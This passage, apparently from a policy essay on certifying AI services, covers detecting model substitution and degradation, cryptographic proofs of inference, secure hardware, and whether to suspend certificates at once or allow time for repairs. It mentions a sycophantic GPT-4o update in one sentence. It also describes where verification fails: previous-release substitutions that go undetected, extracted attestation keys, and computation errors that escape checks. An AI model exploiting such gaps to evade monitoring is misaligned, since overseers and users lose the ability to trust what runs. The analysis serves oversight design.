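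A certifier that ran this check every week would get two or three false alarms a year from a service that had not changed. To cut the chance of a false alarm to one in 1,000 per check, it would have to sample more than twice as many interactions.

### Checking which model is running

All of this assumes that the certifier knows which model it is monitoring. Companies that sell access to AI models don't always supply the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and found signs that some of the services misstated which model they used.

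An outsider can compare a service's replies with those of the genuine model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to both and measured how closely the replies matched, word by word. They repeatedly shuffled the two sets together to see how large a difference could arise by chance. With about ten replies per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit.

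Some changes to a model are hard to detect from its output. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained software to distinguish four models from cheaper copies with less precise weights, and it did no better than guessing. Such a copy might still fail more often in rare situations, and its ordinary replies would not reveal this.

Honest companies also run the same model with different settings, which can cause false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each reply would be if it came from the claimed model. It corrects for settings that affect all the replies, then counts the replies that still look odd. In tests on 26 honest services, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. In 13 of 16 test conditions, it had at least a 69% chance of catching a company that used a substitute model for 10% of replies,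 using 200 requests. Two older methods, including the one from Gao and colleagues, caught none of these substitutions when the researchers adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL* never caught a 10% substitution. This is discouraging for certifiers, who will often need to distinguish one release from the next.

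The method also requires a copy of the claimed model's weights, which most developers of leading models keep secret. A certifier could get access to a copy under secure conditions, or save a large sample of replies when it issues the certificate and compare later replies with the sample.

Cheaper methods can detect that something has changed. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour, for more than four months in total, and recorded the probabilities the models gave to possible first words of a reply. They found 37 suspected changes. Two of the companies they contacted would not give details, though one said it made changes regularly. Hourly checks of one service would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services they could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter disclosed these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*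 (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of replies and costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of that kind.

These checks can't distinguish a new model from new computing equipment, and they don't show whether the service got worse. A certifier could use them to decide when to run a proper behaviour test.

### Proofs and secure hardware

Cryptography can provide much stronger evidence. The company publishes a commitment, a short code tied to the model's exact weights that doesn't reveal them. It then attaches a mathematical proof to a reply, showing that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less, but producing one takes a lot of computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, cite a system that takes nearly 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small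 by current standards.

In November 2026 Anthropic introduced FlashProve, a faster system for provable inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could reveal when a routing service or an attacker has substituted another model. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

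A certifier would need proofs for only a random sample of replies. If it demanded proofs for one in 1,000, and each took 90 times as much computing as processing the prompt, the proofs would add about 9% to the computing used to process prompts. A company that used a substitute model for 10% of its replies would have a 96% chance of failing at least one of the first 30 demands (1 − 0.9^30), provided it could not predict which replies the certifier would choose.

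A more basic problem is that FlashProve and similar systems prove the behaviour of a stand-in that uses whole-number arithmetic. Song (2026) writes in *FlashProve-Next* that the stand-in and the real model can give different answers, especially in long conversations, so an honest company may be unable to prove its own reply. Song's method instead checks random parts of the real model's computation, and the commitment also covers hidden instructions. But at the default settings, a company could get just under half of the computation wrong with no guarantee of being caught. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

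*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time a proof takes from minutes to milliseconds by checking a few of the model's internal values. The guarantee is weaker because it assumes that a different model would produce noticeably different values.

Secure hardware is much closer to everyday use. The chip encrypts the model while it runs and signs a statement identifying the software that the company loaded. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that these protections reduced the number of replies a system could produce by 1% to 3% with good settings and by 30% to 40% with poor ones. Both work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but did not test security.

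The security depends on who has physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reported that researchers with this access had extracted the secret keys used to sign these statements, which would let an attacker run AI software without the protections. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that chipmakers have accepted weaker resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. This is a serious weakness for certification, because an AI company that owns its data centre has physical access to the machines it might want to tamper with. The statement is more convincing if an independent company runs the data centre.

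Even a perfect proof of a model's identity does not show how well the model behaves. On 25 April 2025, such a proof could have shown that ChatGPT was running a new version of GPT-4o, but not that the new version was sycophantic.

### Suspend at once or allow time for repairs

When a certified service gets worse, the certifier can suspend the certificate immediately or give the company a cure period, which is time to fix the fault. The better choice depends on what the certificate gives the company.

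If certification protects a company from lawsuits, an immediate suspension exposes the company to lawsuits over new injuries, like any uncertified competitor, but doesn't shut down the service. Users who depend on the service can keep using it unless the company withdraws it for fear of being sued.

A cure period would leave the protection in place while the company knew about the fault. Suppose the support chatbot from the Ohio example, which has 2 million crisis conversations a year, went from giving harmful replies at a rate of one in 10,000 to one in 500. During a 30-day cure period, it would give about 330 harmful replies instead of 16, and the people injured would still have to overcome the company's protection.

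If a company needs the certificate to operate, suspending it immediately cuts off everyone who depends on the service, as in the earlier example of AI prescription renewals. A short cure period is then easier to justify, unless the fault is very dangerous or the company concealed it. The company can return to the last certified version in the meantime only if it has that version ready to run, as OpenAI did, so a certificate could require companies to keep it ready. Going back does not help if the cause is a change in users or a weakness that the certified version shares. The certifier would then have to restrict the service, for example by requiring the chatbot to pass crisis conversations to a person.

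Since an alarm may be false, the certifier should confirm it with a second sample before suspending anything. To keep that delay from harming injured people, the law could end the developer's protection as of the date of the change that caused the fault. In OpenAI's case, that would have been 24 April. This is strict on a developer whose tests found nothing, but the developer chose to make the change and could have tested it more thoroughly. If a change in users caused the fault, the protection could end when the certifier confirmed the alarm.

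A hospital that only uses the chatbot may not know that the developer has changed it. Like the British driver, the hospital should keep any protection of its own until someone tells it about the suspension. An injured patient could still sue the developer.
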